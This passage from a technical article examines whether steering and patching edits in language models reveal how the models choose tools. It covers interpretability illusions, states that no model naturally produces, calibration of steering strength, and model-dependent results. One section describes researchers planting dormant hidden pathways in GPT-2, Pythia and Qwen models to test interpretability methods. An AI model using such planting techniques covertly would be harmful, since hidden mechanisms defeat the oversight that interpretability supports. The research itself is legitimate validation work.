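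The 29 layers are those where patching in the whole difference recovered at least 20% of the gap. Some cutoff is necessary, because a share of a near-zero recovery is meaningless. But Wu and colleagues chose the layers using the same pairs they then analysed, so the ranges describe only layers where patching already works.

A longer push usually has a larger effect, so they also adjusted for length by dividing each part's recovery by its length as a fraction of the whole difference's length. At Gemma's layer 16, the part along the steering direction recovered less than the remainder (11% against 15%), but it was much shorter. Using the averages in the table, the adjusted figures are about 11/0.46 = 24 and 15/0.89 = 17. After the adjustment, the steering part had the higher figure at all 29 layers, by at least half at 23 of them and by less than 10% at two. This comparison rests on a calculation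 that assumes effects grow in proportion to length, since nobody ran the two parts at equal lengths.

This test can't rule out the illusion by itself. In the toy model, patching the natural difference along the illusory direction raises the decision score from −2 to 1. Full recovery would raise it to 2, so this direction recovers 75% and the remainder recovers the other 25%. Both figures fall within the ranges for the real models, and the illusory direction would still recover more than the remainder after adjusting for length.

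The better defence of tool vectors is that researchers subtract one from another to get a steering direction, which cancels any coordinate that has the same average for both tools. Name score is 0 in both of the toy model's tool vectors, so steering along their difference, (6, 2, 0), can't change it. Distributed alignment search has no such restriction, because it rewards any direction that produces the right output.

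Wu and colleagues also tested whether steering works by directly raising the score of the tool's name. They removed from each steering direction its part along the output directions of all 15 tools, then restored its length. At the peak layers, 91 of 91 switches remained on Gemma, 112 of 122 on Qwen and 52 of 54 on Llama. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched on any of the three models. The edit therefore works by directly raising the name's score at the last layer, but not in the middle layers. The model itself also writes a name this way at the last layer, so the edit's route there is normal, but its success is little evidence of how the model chose the tool.

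### States that the model never produces

Editing a state along a direction with no dormant part can still produce a state the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for patching single coordinates. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. For any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, some combination of natural states will fall outside the shape.

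They found the same divergence in practice whether they added differences of averages, rebuilt states with sparse autoencoders, or patched along trained directions. Patching the whole state at one token avoids the problem at that token because the model produced the copied state itself, but the surrounding tokens still come from another request.

Grant and colleagues call an edited state's divergence from natural states harmless if later layers ignore it, as the toy model ignores topic. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer, or if it changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Which of these applies depends on the claim. If the claim is that an edit can control the call, it doesn't matter if the edit works through a pathway that the model never normally uses. They also added a penalty for unnatural states to the training of patching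 directions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They call it a first step because the penalty also discourages harmless divergence.

In real models nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Each planted unit stays at zero unless activity in a chosen direction exceeds its highest value on any unedited test prompt. The models therefore behave as before on those prompts, and switching the pathways off shows which edits depended on them.

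Distance from natural states at the point of the edit was a misleading warning sign. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures identified the successes that depended on planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because those edits tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the model's decision, while genuine successes often need a larger edit.

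Checking later layers worked better. They reran each edit while holding every later feed-forward neuron within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. A toy version would hold name score at its natural value of 0. The illusory patch's score would then fall from 1 to −2, so it would no longer switch the answer, while steering at a strength of 0.7 would keep its score of 0.8.

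This test detected the planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when they pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC on the three larger models was only 0.39 to 0.70.

Liu and Chen then applied the test to unmodified models. None of the successes from patching a whole state depended heavily on out-of-range activity, and at most 0.2% of those from adding differences of averages did. This result is encouraging for tool vectors, although the tasks were much simpler than choosing a tool. The result also covers only one kind of hidden pathway, because the test caught at most 2.6% of cases when planted pathways kept every neuron within its range.

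Trained directions deserve more suspicion. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes went through out-of-range pathways when these were available. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen kept the search from using the main direction it normally finds and the states' leading principal component. It still succeeded 154 times on the "is" or "are" task, and 49 of those successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen treat these 49 as candidates, because later layers may react to the clamping itself.

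### Strength and units

How far an edit pushes the state also affects whether the result is informative. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested steering towards concepts such as Paris in 17 models. Researchers usually multiply the raw difference of averages by a fixed coefficient, but the same coefficient can produce edits of different relative sizes in different models. Across five Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a coefficient of 1 displaced the state by 12% to 27% of its length, with no clear relation to model size.

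They propose four controls:

1. Choose the layer, the strength and anything else adjustable on one set of concepts, and measure the effect on another.
2. Set the size of the push as a fraction c of the state's length, h′ = h + c|h| d/|d|.
3. Check that the direction for Paris makes words for Paris more likely relative to words for a control such as Tokyo, that the direction for Tokyo does the reverse, and that random directions do neither.
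4. Compare the results with shuffled labels or invented concepts, and report confidence intervals.

With comparable units, the effect rose with strength, peaked at a low or intermediate value and then fell, as stronger pushes damaged the output. It also varied sharply by layer. At one fixed layer and strength, the share of concepts that passed the checks ranged from 25% to 88% across the five models. With both settings chosen on held-out concepts, the share ranged from 71% to 100%.

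The raw measurements had also suggested that larger models are easier to steer, with the effect growing at every step up in size. After calibration, the estimated slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The trend was no longer statistically detectable, but five models are too few to rule out a moderate one. In a separate comparison that used the stricter measure throughout, raw units with a fixed layer gave a slope of +0.22, also not significant. The original trend therefore came from a combination of the units, the choice of layer and strength, and how the effect was measured, rather than from the units alone.

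The tool-calling experiments also use raw differences. Two tool vectors of equal length with a cosine of c are √(2(1 − c)) times that length apart. The average cosine for 200 tools is 0.960 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.792 on Qwen 3 4B, so a strength of 0.7 would move the state by about 20% of its length on Gemma and 45% on Qwen. But a fraction of the state's length isn't obviously a better unit than raw strength here, because much of that length is common to all tools, and a raw strength of 1 covers the whole distance from one tool's average to the other's.

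The strength also determines which layer looks best. The table shows Wu and colleagues' results for their main tool list, as the number of pairs switched out of 210.

| Model and layer | Strength 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, peak | 32 | 89 | 142 | 188 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last | 61 | 119 | 132 | 135 |
| Qwen 3 4B, peak | 56 | 125 | 158 | 171 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last | 80 | 150 | 151 | 154 |
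| Llama 3.1 8B, peak | 21 | 53 | 128 | 157 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 62 | 125 | 148 | 157 |

At a strength of 0.7, which the main experiments use, the last layer does better than the peak layer on all three models. At a strength of 2, the peak layer does better on two models and ties on the third. One reason is that edits at the last layer are limited to the first token of the name.

These counts don't fall at high strengths, but they cover only the tool's name, so they wouldn't show damage to the rest of the call. Above a strength of 1, the edit also moves the state past the target tool's average. In the toy model, steering at 2 gives (9, 3, 0), three times as far out as the search state. The researchers didn't test random directions at strengths above 0.7, so the highest counts are the least informative about the model's normal behaviour.

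### Results that change with the model

Careful calibration doesn't make steering methods work everywhere. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested three methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It doesn't edit hidden states. The other two are function vectors, built from attention heads as described earlier, and task vectors, which replace the hidden state with one from a prompt that contains examples of the task.

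DoLa, which compares a model's last layer with an earlier one, raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Of the other nine models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, even though Da Silva and colleagues reported the best settings they had found for each. DoLa depends on factual answers emerging gradually over the layers. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers started rising at the same layer, so the comparison did little to separate them.

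Results for function vectors and task vectors again varied widely across up to 36 models from 14 families. The tests covered every layer for both methods and, for function vectors, between 2 and 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. A badly chosen layer or strength is therefore unlikely to explain all of the failures, and some of the models probably carry out the same task differently.

Tool steering has worked on larger models from three families, but that doesn't show that they all choose tools in the same way. Component patching gives some evidence of a difference, since a few attention heads stand out in Gemma 3 4B but not in Qwen 3 4B.

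### Evidence that an edit uses the normal route

The evidence for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is a good example. In unedited runs, the direction clearly separates sentences by the order of the names. The heads already known to write this information write along it. Its cosine with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues could therefore follow the signal from the components that write it to those that read it, without relying only on the edit's effect.

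They recommend working in the residual stream because everything that earlier components contribute at a token has to pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass a feed-forward layer, as it does in their example. Wu and colleagues do edit the residual stream.

Nobody has traced the rest of the route for tool calls. A natural place to start is the middle-layer attention that brings tool information to the last prompt token. If the steering direction is part of the normal route, the output of that attention should differ along this direction between ordinary weather and search requests. Later components that make the tool's name more likely should respond to that difference in unedited runs, including those where the model chooses the wrong tool.

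The edited run should also resemble a normal one in the layers after the edit. If steering makes a model respond to a weather request with a search call, later neurons should have activations, and combinations of activations, similar to those in ordinary search calls. Clamping the neurons to those patterns should still produce a search call. If it doesn't, the edit probably relied on activity that ordinary search calls don't produce, although later layers' reactions to the clamping could also be responsible.
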